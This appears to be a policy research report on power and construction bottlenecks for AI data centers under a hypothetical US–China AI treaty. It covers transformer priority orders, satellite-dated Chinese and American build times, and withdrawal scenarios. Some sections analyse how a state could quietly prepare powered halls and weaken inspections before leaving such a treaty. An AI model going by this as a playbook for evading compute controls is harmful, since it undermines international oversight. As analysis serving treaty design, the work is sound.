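The United States kept a version of that wartime system. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026) explains that, under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can give a contract a priority rating, which requires the supplier to meet its terms even if other customers' orders suffer. Orders rated DO take precedence over unrated orders, and orders rated DX, for programs of the highest national priority, take precedence over DO orders. The supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so an order for the bushings in a rated transformer is also rated.

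The Defense Production Act's definition of national defense includes energy production and construction, so a president could probably give priority ratings to orders for an AI cluster's transformers. The law firm Foley reports that Siemens Energy's new plant in Charlotte should eventually make 57 large transformers a year. The five needed for a 1 GW site would take up about a month of the plant's output.

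Taking wider control of a market through allocations is harder. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a rule published in December, requires officials to find first that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that they can't otherwise meet defense needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. The Department of Energy calls any request for allocations "extraordinary". Priority orders also exclude employment contracts, so the government can't use them to compel people to wind transformers.

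The act doesn't apply to foreign factories, which supplied 82% of America's large transformers in 2019. It also doesn't override state decisions on where lines and power stations are built. The American government therefore has less control than the Chinese government over the slowest step for a site that needs a long new line.

In early 2001, during California's electricity crisis, the federal government used priority orders to make gas companies keep supplying a nearly bankrupt utility. Its recent actions on grid equipment have mostly involved money. President Biden declared transformers essential to national defense in the White House's *Memorandum on Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303* (2022), yet average waits for power transformers were still over two years in 2025.

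President Trump made a similar finding in April 2026. The White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) covers transformers, core steel, circuit breakers and much else. It lets the energy secretary buy equipment, promise to buy it or finance factories. A legal analysis, Mondaq's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy*, notes that such findings don't directly require companies to do anything.

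In July 2025, Congress set aside $1 billion for purchases under the Defense Production Act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists up to $425 million for 13 coal plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal and $42 million for a gas pipeline. The power grid has received less. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Alaska Railbelt Transmission Project* (2026) reports government support for a second high-voltage link in Alaska, announced in autumn 2026. That autumn the government also announced up to $50 million for lines in Virginia and West Virginia.

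The Virginia money will pay for better conductors and line sensors. In *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026), the Department of Energy promises 290 MW of extra capacity one to four years sooner than conventional upgrades would. The department says the project will take 48 months, while Roll Call reports two years. The added 290 MW is less than a third of what a 1 GW site needs.

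A separate program offers $237 million for grid equipment, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity* (2026). Most of it will go to American-made materials and parts, but up to $50 million is for refurbishing and reusing old equipment. The refurbishment money could help sooner, since repairing a transformer usually takes less time than making one.

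Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act also lets the energy secretary order power stations to run and temporary connections to be made during a war or an emergency such as a sudden increase in demand. Since May 2025 the Department of Energy has used it repeatedly to keep old coal plants open past their closing dates, beginning with the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan. Using it to connect a training cluster would be new, and somebody would probably sue.

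If a rival left a treaty and American officials considered the matter urgent enough, they could therefore copy part of China's advantage. A rated order to a domestic factory would cut the average transformer wait from 29.5 months to 6 to 12 months, about as long as a Chinese buyer waits without a rated order. The first few sites would get this shorter wait, until rated orders began to queue behind one another.

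## How fast Chinese AI data centers have been built

China can make transformers quickly and connect some sites within months, but it hasn't built AI data centers faster than the US has. Two of its largest campuses took 15 and 20 months from land clearing to first operation, compared with 13 months for the first phase of OpenAI's site at Abilene. Chinese companies were short of chips at the time and had little reason to hurry, so a state with chips in stock might well build faster.

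### What the claims rest on

In late November 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that an American data center takes about three years from breaking ground to a working AI supercomputer. In China, he added, "they can build a hospital in a weekend", according to Paoli's *Nvidia CEO says data centers take about 3 years to construct* (2025). He was probably thinking of Huoshenshan, an emergency hospital Wuhan built in about ten days in early 2020 by joining prefabricated rooms on a concrete base. That is good evidence of how fast a Chinese city can build when the government puts one project first. But Huang cited no Chinese data center, and a hospital needs far less cooling and electrical equipment than a data center does.

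His American figure of three years is also too long for a first phase. It is closer to the time the slower American sites need to reach a full gigawatt.

In May 2026, Leah Fahy, an economist at the research firm Capital Economics, said in Al Jazeera's *China's secret weapon in AI race with US?* that "modular Huawei data centres can now be constructed in six months," while American equivalents take at least a year. A factory builds the rooms of a modular data center with the racks, cooling and wiring already inside, while another crew prepares the site. Fahy's statement gives no location or size, and size matters a great deal to the comparison. A center that Huawei helped to build in Tianjin has 41 modular rooms and a planned capacity of 300 petaflops, according to Li's *Huawei helps build a new AI computing center*. One H100 provides roughly a petaflop (10^15 operations a second), so the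 center would match about 300 of them.

Six months is easy to believe for a project like that. It may also be possible for one phase of a larger campus, because the telecom company China Unicom expects each phase of comparable data centers in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, to take at least six months. But no Chinese campus of 100 MW or more with a dated satellite record has gone from bare land to first operation that fast.

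### Horinger, building by building

Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. The dates below come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

| Date | Event | Months since clearing | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8, 2023 | Land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
| February 24, 2025 | Building 1 structurally complete, Building 4 nearly so | 16½ | 0 |
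| June 11, 2025 | Building 1 running | 20 | 42 |
| May 12, 2026 | Building 4 running | 31 | 87 |
| August 18, 2026 | Building 5 running | 34 | 170 |
| December 2026, estimate | Building 2 running | 38 | 216 |
| February 2028, estimate | Building 6 running | 52 | 351 |

Building 1 was running less than four months after its structure was seen to be complete. Building 4 lacked only some cooling towers on the same day in February 2025, and by June workers had mostly finished the paving and landscaping around it, but it took almost 15 months to start. Huawei cleared the land for Building 3 in 2023 and still hadn't begun building there in August 2026.

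The Horinger buildings took about two years on average from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation. Huawei left one of them almost finished for about a year, so this average is a poor measure of how fast its contractors can work.

### How Epoch AI dates and sizes a site

Researchers at Epoch AI count the cooling units in satellite images and estimate from their type and size how much heat they can remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

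IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the true figure for Horinger, estimated at 170 MW, could easily be from 120 to 240 MW.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that the four completed AI buildings have room for 286 MW. The 216 MW in the table is lower because Epoch AI assumes that only about 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the wider Horinger area. The number of chips is even less certain, because Cottier and Bye infer the chip models from Huawei's sales about four months before each building opened. They estimate that 81,000 H100-equivalents are in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

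In satellite images, water vapor above the cooling towers and colored traces around the fans are signs that a building is running. Turning fan blades leave these traces because the satellite's camera records different colors at slightly different moments. At an Alibaba site in Hebei province, snow lay in some of the fan openings in December 2025, a sign that those chillers were off, since warm air from running chillers would have melted it.

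Each image gives only the latest date by which something had happened. Building 4 showed no clear sign of running on March 5, 2026 and was running on May 12, so it could have started up to two months earlier than the table suggests. For American sites, Epoch AI can often check the images against permits and company filings, which are harder to find for Chinese sites. These errors are too small for the true time to be six months rather than 20, because Building 1 was only just structurally complete after 16½ months.

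### Ulanqab, Wuhu and Zhangbei

The data center company VNET built faster at Ulanqab, about two hours by road from Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts the start of land clearing in March 2024 and the start of operation, at 38 MW, in July 2025. By December 2025 the site had 221 MW, more than Horinger has now. Epoch AI estimated the operating dates by assuming that each building needed three months of fitting out once its structure was complete.

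Epoch AI estimates that VNET's first five buildings each took roughly a year from cleared ground to operation. The next four, on land cleared in late 2024, were still unfinished in mid-2026 and seem likely to take about two years. The company, climate and local grid were the same for both groups, so VNET evidently could have built the later group faster, unless the first group had used up the available power.

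Huawei's other large campus is at Wuhu, on the Yangtze, where it shares a 760-acre "data island" with three telecom companies, according to TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country*. Epoch AI estimates that a building there, similar to those at Horinger, took 550 days (18 months) to become fully operational. Another computing center in the city is taking much longer. Construction began in late 2023, and its four data centers and other buildings are expected to be finished in early 2027, according to World Construction Network.

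According to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*, Alibaba started work at Zhangbei, in Hebei, in May 2024 and had 85 MW running 16 months later, in September 2025, and 169 MW after 20 months, in January 2026. At least part of the project was an upgrade with new chillers, so it shouldn't count as a new build.

Two other sites may be larger, but their construction start dates have not been published. The Chinese AI company Z.ai has finished building a 1 GW data center and switched part of it on, according to Tom's Hardware. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reports that the energy company Envision has completed what it calls the world's largest single-unit AI computing facility. If either was built in a year, the assessment of how fast China can build AI data centers would change considerably.

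### The same stages in the United States

A single Chinese building is most fairly compared with a small American one. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists a 28 MW building for the cloud company CoreWeave in Dalton, Georgia. Builders had cleared the ground by May 2025, and the building was running by February 2026. For campuses, Bisnow cites SemiAnalysis' estimate that large clusters built by firms such as Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months. The estimate appears in a comparison with the time Colossus 2 took to reach 200 MW. The table leaves out Colossus 2 because xAI started there with an existing warehouse.

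| Stage | Chinese sites (months) | American sites (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Campus, land clearing to first operation | VNET 15, Horinger 20 | Abilene 13 |
| Campus, land clearing to about 200 MW | VNET 20, Horinger 34 (170 MW) | About 15 |
| One building, land clearing to operation | VNET 12 to 24 | Dalton under 10 |
| One building, start of shell to full operation | Wuhu 18, Horinger about 24 | Dalton under 10 |
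| Campus, land clearing to about 1 GW with cooling | VNET 41 (projected) | 12 to 43 (mostly projected) |

The fastest Chinese campus took two months longer than Abilene to reach first operation and about five months longer than the American clusters to reach 200 MW. These differences are small given so few sites, but they are still hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese builders need half as much time as American ones.

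Dalton expanded an existing data center site, so power was probably nearby. The table also leaves out any time spent securing a grid connection before construction. If Chinese developers get power sooner, they could complete the whole project faster even if they are slower by the table's measure.

China is further behind in computing capacity than in construction time. Horinger reached 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, had about 80,000 in August 2024, when it was the world's largest, according to Epoch AI. In Epoch AI's latest figures, Colossus 2 has 1,475,000, or 18 times as many as Horinger. Its power, 1,246 MW, is only about seven times Horinger's.

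All of Inner Mongolia had 363,000 petaflops of computing capacity by August 2026, nearly four times as much as two years earlier, according to People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). If the official figure counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, the region has about a quarter of that one American site's capacity.

### Too few chips to fill the buildings

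A shortage of chips is the main reason for this record. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output by computing capacity and wouldn't fill Colossus 2. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor, and has been using foreign stock it bought or smuggled in earlier years.

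Builders' plans depend on chip supply. DeepSeek, an AI company, intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, but the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make, according to TechNode (2026). Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total 2026 output of that chip at about 320,000. The roughly 1 GW site could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Because the schedule depends on chips, finishing the halls a year earlier would gain the company very little.

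*AI infrastructure buildout to ramp up next year*, by Fahy's own firm, Capital Economics, also says that China lagged in building data centers because its chip supply was insufficient. According to *Leaders are hoping it will make up for its weakness in chips*, UBS analyst Ken Liu expects China to add 25 GW of AI data centers by 2029, after only 5 GW in two years, but says this depends on much higher domestic chip production.

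Huawei had enough chips to fill Horinger sooner if it had prioritized that site. Customers had bought about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger had used 11% of them by August. A government that wanted one big cluster could have sent several times as many chips there.

### Demand, winter and power

Weak demand was a reasonable explanation in 2024. The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024) described new centers with too few users, partly because domestic chips from different makers were hard to combine into large clusters. But Alibaba's data centers in Ulanqab ran out of capacity after demand surged in late 2023, according to Caixin Global (2026). Chinese companies have also spent less than American ones. In 2025 Goldman Sachs expected China's leading internet firms to invest over $70 billion the following year,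 15–20% of what their American counterparts would. It's hard to tell how much of that gap is due to caution and how much to limits on the chips Chinese companies can buy.

Winter probably slows construction. Outdoor concrete work in Inner Mongolia usually stops or slows for four or five months a year. Huawei cleared land at Horinger in October and went through two winters before the first building was running. VNET started in March, went through one winter, and took five months less. Winter will affect more projects in future, because over half of the planned capacity is now in the north and northwest, where power is cheaper and land easier to get, according to The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026). But the building in Wuhu, where winters are mild, still took 18 months, longer than VNET's early ones in Ulanqab.

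People who have visited Chinese data centers mostly don't think power is the limit. *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Rui Ma, who runs the media company Tech Buzz China, toured several AI hubs in 2025 and said people there "treated energy availability as a given". Ma isn't an energy expert, and a visitor sees the places where data centers already have power.

The construction dates don't rule out a power delay. The three northern substation projects described earlier would take 12 to 25 months, about as long as the first buildings at Horinger and Ulanqab took. Horinger's Building 4 is also in a different zone from Building 1, so it may have had to wait for its own power supply. The missing cooling towers make a power delay less likely, because a company waiting only for electricity would probably have had its cooling ready.

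### Evidence that would tell them apart

If chips are the main limit, inspections or thermal images should show finished data halls with power and cooling but few working servers. If power is the limit, they should show servers installed beside an unfinished substation, and owners bringing in generators as xAI did in Memphis. Chip rental prices would help distinguish a chip shortage from weak demand, since they should rise if customers are competing for too few chips and fall if the halls lack users.

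A large shipment of foreign chips would better show whether current build times reflect a lack of chips or slow construction and power. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that exports of three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and could let it build some of the world's largest AI data centers. If new campuses still took 15 to 20 months after such a shipment, construction or power must be slow in its own right. If they took less than a year, the current build times would mostly reflect the lack of chips, and would be a poor guide to how fast a state could build if it left a treaty with a large stock of them.

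## How long power would delay a cluster after withdrawal

The last of the four premises is that power, rather than chips or buildings, would otherwise set the date. This would mostly be untrue if China had to build on open land, because power could be ready 8 to 15 months after work began, but the computer halls only after 12 to 20 months. Power would matter more if the state already had an empty building. It would cause no delay if the chips could go into data centers that already have a grid connection.

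### From chips to megawatts

A cluster needs power only as fast as its chips arrive. Suppose a state's factories send it 50,000 AI chips a month, which is 40% of Huawei's expected average output of 125,000 a month in 2026.

A building under construction at Huawei's Horinger campus gives an idea of how much power each accelerator needs. Building 6 will reportedly have room for 100,000 of them, and Epoch AI assumes that 76% of the places will be in use. It projects that the building will raise the campus's IT power from 216 to 351 MW:

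135 MW / 76,000 = 1.8 kW per accelerator

The Nvidia chips at Abilene need a similar amount of power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that 100,000 of them need more than 200 MW, or a little over 2 kW each.

The cluster's demand for IT power is then:

IT power in MW = 0.0018 × (chips in stock + monthly deliveries × months)

A cluster that starts with no stock and receives 50,000 chips a month needs another 90 MW each month, reaching about 1.1 GW after a year. Cooling and electrical losses raise the site's total to 1.4 GW, at the usual ratio of 1.3. This total is proportional to deliveries, so 25,000 chips a month would need 0.7 GW after a year and Huawei's entire output would need 3.5 GW. It is also proportional to the power per chip, which could easily be 40% higher or lower.

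One 300 MVA transformer can power 219 MW of IT equipment, which is less than two and a half months of chip deliveries. The state would have to bring another transformer into service about every ten weeks, and Chinese factories could easily supply them at that rate. Finishing enough buildings would be harder. The new chips would fill a hall the size of Building 6 every two months, and Huawei's halls take 18 to 24 months from the start of the shell to full operation, so 9 to 12 halls would have to be under construction at any time. In August 2026, Building 6 was the only new hall under construction at Horinger.

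Because chips keep arriving, a wait for power delays a training run by less than its own length. Each of these accelerators does about half the work of an H100, by Epoch AI's estimates, so a month's deliveries equal about 24,000 H100s. At 40% efficiency, they perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations a month. If the state ran every chip as soon as it arrived, the total after t months would be:

½ × 2.6 × 10^25 × t²

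That reaches 5 × 10^26 operations, about the size of Grok 4's training run, after just over six months. If no chip could run until month 12, then 600,000 would start together and finish the same work before the end of month 14. The 12-month wait would cost about seven months. A state that left the treaty with all 600,000 already in stock would lose the full 12. (This ignores the difficulty of adding chips to a run that has already started.)

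### A state with surplus power, its own factories and priority

In the schedules below, work starts at month 0, and the state has prepared nothing beforehand. Bold type marks the critical path. The first schedule is for a site on open land in China, near a power line or substation with spare capacity.

| Step | Takes (months) | Done by month | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid company's checks and supply plan | 1–2 | 1–2 | Guangdong's time limits |
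| Site substation | 6 | 7–8 | Chindata's substation at Lingqiu |
| Large transformers, with priority | 6–12 | 6–12 | Making time without a queue |
| Installing and testing the transformers | 2–3 | 8–15 | Estimate |
| **Building shell** | 9–16½ | 9–16½ | Ulanqab and Horinger |
| **Servers and cooling** | 3–4 | 12–20 | Ulanqab and Horinger |

Power would usually be ready before the data halls. It would be late only if the transformers were slow to arrive and the halls were built quickly, and then by three months at most. If the halls took 15 months or more, getting the transformers in six months instead of 12 would not make the cluster ready any sooner.

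Power would become the bottleneck in two cases. The first is if the area had no spare capacity. The grid company would then need a new 500 kV substation, which ordinarily takes three to five years and would probably take at least one under a government order. The second is if the state built its data halls faster than Chinese companies have built theirs while short of chips. If it matched the ten months taken by the small American building at Dalton, slow transformers could delay the cluster by up to five months.

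Power would cause a longer delay if the cluster went into an existing empty building. Workers can fit one out with servers in four to five months, but the transformers still take 8 to 15 months to arrive and enter service. Power would therefore delay the cluster by 3 to 11 months, and priority at the transformer factory would be useful.

### A market economy with bridge power

An American company can avoid the wait for large transformers by generating its own electricity. The next table gives the month by which each step is complete for a company that copies Colossus 1 and for one that starts on open land and orders new generators.

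| Step | Empty building, rented generators | Open land, new generators | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air permit | After start-up | Under 1 to 12 | Colossus 1; Abilene and industry warnings |
| Generators delivered | 1–2 | **12–24** | Colossus 1; makers' delivery times |
| Generators installed | 2–3 | **13–25** | Truck-mounted machines |
| Switchgear and small transformers | From stock | 10–11 | US averages, mid-2025 |
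| Building shell | 0 | 8 | Abilene |
| Servers and cooling | **4–5** | 13 | Colossus 1; Abilene |

In the first case, the cluster's start date depends on when the servers are ready, so getting power sooner would not bring it forward. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider Colossus 1 unrepresentative, partly because xAI ran its turbines before it had formal air permits.

On open land, the start date usually depends on when the generators arrive. Cutting their arrival from month 24 to month 12 would bring the start forward by a year, but any further cut wouldn't help because the halls wouldn't be ready. Fuel cells, which can arrive in three to four months, would therefore be no better than a turbine that arrived after 12. The range of 13 to 25 months agrees fairly well with the 12 to 18 months that people in the industry gave Phillips-Robins and colleagues for sites with their own generators.

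Companies reduce the cost of a late power supply by taking delivery of their chips near the end of construction. A state that already has a stock of chips when it leaves a treaty can't do that. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect more companies to face the same problem as they sign longer contracts with fixed delivery dates, which could leave chips in warehouses if the power is late.

### Data centers that already have a connection

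A treaty that allowed people to keep using existing AI models would leave many chips in working data centers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would place the larger data centers under monitoring. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, operators would have to switch the chips off. A state that left the treaty and kept the chips could probably restart them within days or weeks, since the power, cooling and network would already be in place.

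Chips in storage would take longer to bring online. Epoch AI allows three months to fit out a finished building with AI servers. An air-cooled hall might need liquid cooling first, and Core Scientific planned on about a year for its 200 MW refit. Moving the chips and refitting the halls would determine the schedule in this case, so getting power sooner would not shorten it.

China already has a lot of suitable capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* attributes about 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. At 1.3 to 1.8 kW each, they would need 1.5 to 2 GW of IT power. If most of them are running, China must already have that power. The state could replace these chips with new ones and so power 16 to 22 months of deliveries without building a new substation. But the sites are scattered, so it would be hard to use them all for one training run.

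### Chips and power on one calendar

The next table sets the three schedules beside the assumed chip deliveries. The first two schedules start on open land.

| Month | Chips delivered | IT power they need (MW) | State with priority | Bridge power | Existing connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Clears land, orders transformers | Clears land, orders generators | Takes out old servers |
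| 3 | 150,000 | 270 | Builds substation and shell | Builds shell | First new chips run |
| 8 | 400,000 | 720 | Earliest date for power | Shell complete | More chips run |
| 12 | 600,000 | 1,080 | Earliest start for the cluster | First generators arrive | Slowest refits finish |
| 13 | 650,000 | 1,170 | Fast sites add halls | Earliest start for the cluster | |
| 15 | 750,000 | 1,350 | Latest date for power | Fast sites add halls | |
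| 20 | 1,000,000 | 1,800 | Latest start for the cluster | Slow sites wait for generators | |
| 25 | 1,250,000 | 2,250 | | Latest start for the cluster | |

In either of the first two schedules, at least 600,000 chips are already waiting when the first hall opens, more than one hall can hold. Colossus 2 reached 946 MW of IT power in 15½ months, an average of about 61 MW a month. That is enough to power 34,000 more of these accelerators each month, so even the fastest large builder on record, working at a single site, would fall behind the assumed deliveries. A state could keep up by building at several sites at once.

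The following table shows how much of the delay comes from power alone (all figures in months).

| Route | Power ready | Halls and servers ready | Cluster runs | Delay from power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with priority, open land | 8–15 | 12–20 | 12–20 | 0–3 |
| State with priority, empty building | 8–15 | 4–5 | 8–15 | 3–11 |
| Bridge power, open land | 13–25 | 13 | 13–25 | 0–12 |
| Bridge power, empty building | 2–3 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 0 |
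| Existing connection | 0 | 0–12 | 0–12 | 0 |

An American company with an empty factory and rented generators would start sooner than the Chinese state would if it waited for new transformers. The state could also avoid that wait for as long as it had generators to requisition.

### Preparation before withdrawal

A state could complete most of these steps before announcing its plan to leave the treaty. It could build a substation with more capacity than its customers need, store spare transformers, and build data halls with power and water but no servers. It would then only have to add the servers, which takes three to five months. This would save 7 to 17 months compared with starting on open land, more than a priority order for transformers could save.

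Companies and governments already do all of this for commercial reasons. France has identified "turnkey" sites for large AI data centers, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor newsletter, recommends buying an existing building instead of bare land. It also describes a Crusoe factory in Colorado that makes container-sized modules of about 1 MW with the power equipment, cooling and racks inside. Crusoe can deploy them in as little as three months.

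The proposed treaties would not forbid such preparation. *How to Catch a GPU* sorts the policies in eight proposals into categories, such as inspecting chip factories, registering chip locations and checking what chips are computing. Five of the eight would monitor power consumption, but no category restricts transformers or substations.

Inspectors could easily see the equipment. Scher and colleagues note that even public satellite images show the power lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much electricity as a large data center. They suggest inspecting every smelter to check that nobody has turned one into a secret data center. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would show up in satellite images.

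The purpose of a new substation is much harder to determine. One with 1 GW of spare capacity could serve a smelter, a steelworks or a city that planners expect to grow, and China's main grid company deliberately builds ahead of demand. Analysts identify data centers in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment, so a hall without any could be mistaken for a warehouse. Even a hall that is plainly a data center may be empty for an innocent reason, such as the chip shortage that probably delayed Huawei's Building 4. Under a treaty, a company waiting for customers and a government preparing to leave could look the same in satellite images.

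Racks that can take 100 kW each, and the liquid cooling that goes with them, would be among the more suspicious signs, because ordinary cloud servers don't need them. An operator who pays for a 1 GW connection but draws only 50 MW for years would also look suspicious, although land speculators in Texas might show the same pattern.

The draft treaty's inspections are poorly suited to this problem. A challenge inspection requires credible information about dangerous AI activities, and none take place in an empty hall. It also requires the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own site while preparing to withdraw.

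### Twelve months' notice or four

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would disarm a departing state during its 12-month notice period. The state must give up or disable its chip clusters and help the other parties certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. Cooperation also lowers the risk of "Protective Actions", such as cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes, which remain possible after withdrawal. Scher and colleagues say they found no close precedent for these exit duties.

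A state that refused to cooperate could use the same 12 months to build. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that the parties could add. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or put important data centers in third countries. They could also make new chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licenses. With safeguards like these, a powered building would be of little use to the departing state until it had made its own chips.

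Other treaties have notice periods from three months to two years. Finke lists three months for New START and the Biological Weapons Convention, six for the original START treaty, and 12 for the Paris Agreement. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and its navy used the time to design the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty allowed. Workers laid its keel in November 1937, less than a year after the limits expired.

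Finke's four months are instead meant to let members resume their own work in time to stay ahead of a state outside the agreement. In his scenario, that state was previously far behind, but it acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data center. He recommends four months because the fastest frontier data center so far took about that long to build, while the fastest planned gigawatt site would take 12. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. Finke would not include a withdrawal clause at all if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

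Suppose the members discover the building after two months and give notice the same day. With four months' notice, they would be free of the treaty in month 6. A rival that needed 12 months would still be building, but one that needed four months would already have been running its cluster for two. The members would then have to rely on their existing lead. With 12 months' notice, they would not be free until month 14. The draft treaty can use the longer period because its members would try to stop the rival instead of racing it.

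The four-month build was Colossus 1, so it is a fair minimum only for a builder that also starts with an empty building and generators to rent. A rival that repeated this today would have a much smaller cluster relative to the largest site, which has doubled in size every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 now has about 15 times as much computing capacity as Colossus 1 had after four months. The 12-month plan was for Colossus 2, which took slightly longer.

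The assumption that the rival already has its chips matters more. At 50,000 accelerators a month, a rival without a stock would need four months to match Colossus 1's initial computing capacity and almost nine months to fill a 1 GW site. Collecting the chips for a small cluster would take as long as the fastest construction. The members would have several more months to notice the deliveries and react if the cluster were large, and could accept a longer notice period.

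A low limit on training would have the opposite effect. For this calculation, Finke assumes the limit is about what one American data center contributes to a current frontier run. The draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations is far lower, and 1,000 H100s drawing 1.3 MW of IT power would reach it in about a month. A few existing server rooms could supply that much power. Finke acknowledges that a smaller minimum size could shorten construction, and at 1.3 MW new construction might not be needed at all.

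Finke's scenario also leaves out the case in which the departing member is the danger. If the treaty lets the member keep its chips and build during the notice period, it can finish much of the work before it leaves. The table shows how many months after its exit the cluster would start.

| Route | Total time | After 4 months' notice | After 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips installed in a working data center | Under 1 | 0 | 0 |
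| Stored chips moved to a connected hall | 3–12 | 0–8 | 0 |
| Empty building, rented generators | 4–5 | 0–1 | 0 |
| State with priority, open land | 12–20 | 8–16 | 0–8 |
| American site that waits for the grid | 25–30 | 21–26 | 13–18 |

A longer notice period gives the other parties more warning, but it also gives the departing state more time to arrange power. Only a ban on building large powered halls during that period, or the removal of the chips, would preserve the delay after withdrawal.

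### If Plan A breaks down

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centers that each side can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the two countries let AI advance under a shared ceiling, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, and delay superintelligence until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* describes the collapse of the deal as the greatest risk of moving too slowly, and cites the suspension and expiry of New START as a precedent.

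Computing capacity keeps growing under the plan, which would make a collapse more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that total capacity would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase is two such steps, and a ten-thousandfold increase is four:

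5² = 25 and 5⁴ = 625

A country that broke the deal would not have to wait for power, because the plan's data centers would already be running. An intelligence explosion that would have lasted a year is estimated to take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If those estimates are roughly right, a country that had to wait six months for a transformer would be far too late.

The plan would deter violations by making each side able to destroy the other's data centers. American ones would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. Chips would also need regular "continue" messages from the rival government. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because both countries would lose most of their computing capacity and the victim of the violation would be no closer to winning the race.

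If the countries did destroy the data centers, power would matter again, because the chips they kept in "cold storage" would need halls and electricity. Each country's reserve would be proportional to the chips it had before the deal. Forethought gives the United States 80% of this reserve and China 8%. The United States would then have about ten times as many chips to power, so China's spare generation would be less of an advantage than it appears.

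### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan's model gives a way to estimate how much a power delay is worth to the other parties. A country will be tempted to break a pause secretly unless it runs enough risk that its rival will find out in time. In Gan's example, a chance of about 32% is enough. The monitoring needed to deter cheating is:

m ≥ ξ / w

Here m is the expected number of findings per month while a country is cheating, w is the response window in months, and ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. In Gan's example ξ is 0.383, and neither country will pay for more than 0.0556 findings a month. The shortest window that can support the agreement is therefore:

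0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

The follower's catch-up time falls as computing capacity grows during the pause, and it drops below 6.89 months in month 18.9. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but neither side would have reason to join if it cost twice as much.

Gan defines the window as the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart, which the example sets to zero. Adding the follower's wait for power gives an approximate extension of the model:

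window = catch-up time + follower's power delay − leader's restart time

A six-month power delay would raise the window in month 24 from 5.7 months to as much as 11.7, well above the minimum. The gain would be smaller if the follower's stock of chips grew while it waited. The leader's readiness matters just as much. If the leader had put its chips in storage and needed four months to get them running, the window would be eight months at the start of the pause and would fall below the minimum after about four months instead of 19.

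These dates depend on invented payoffs and on the assumption that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after restarting. The added months also disappear if the follower uses data centers it runs for ordinary customers, because those already have power.
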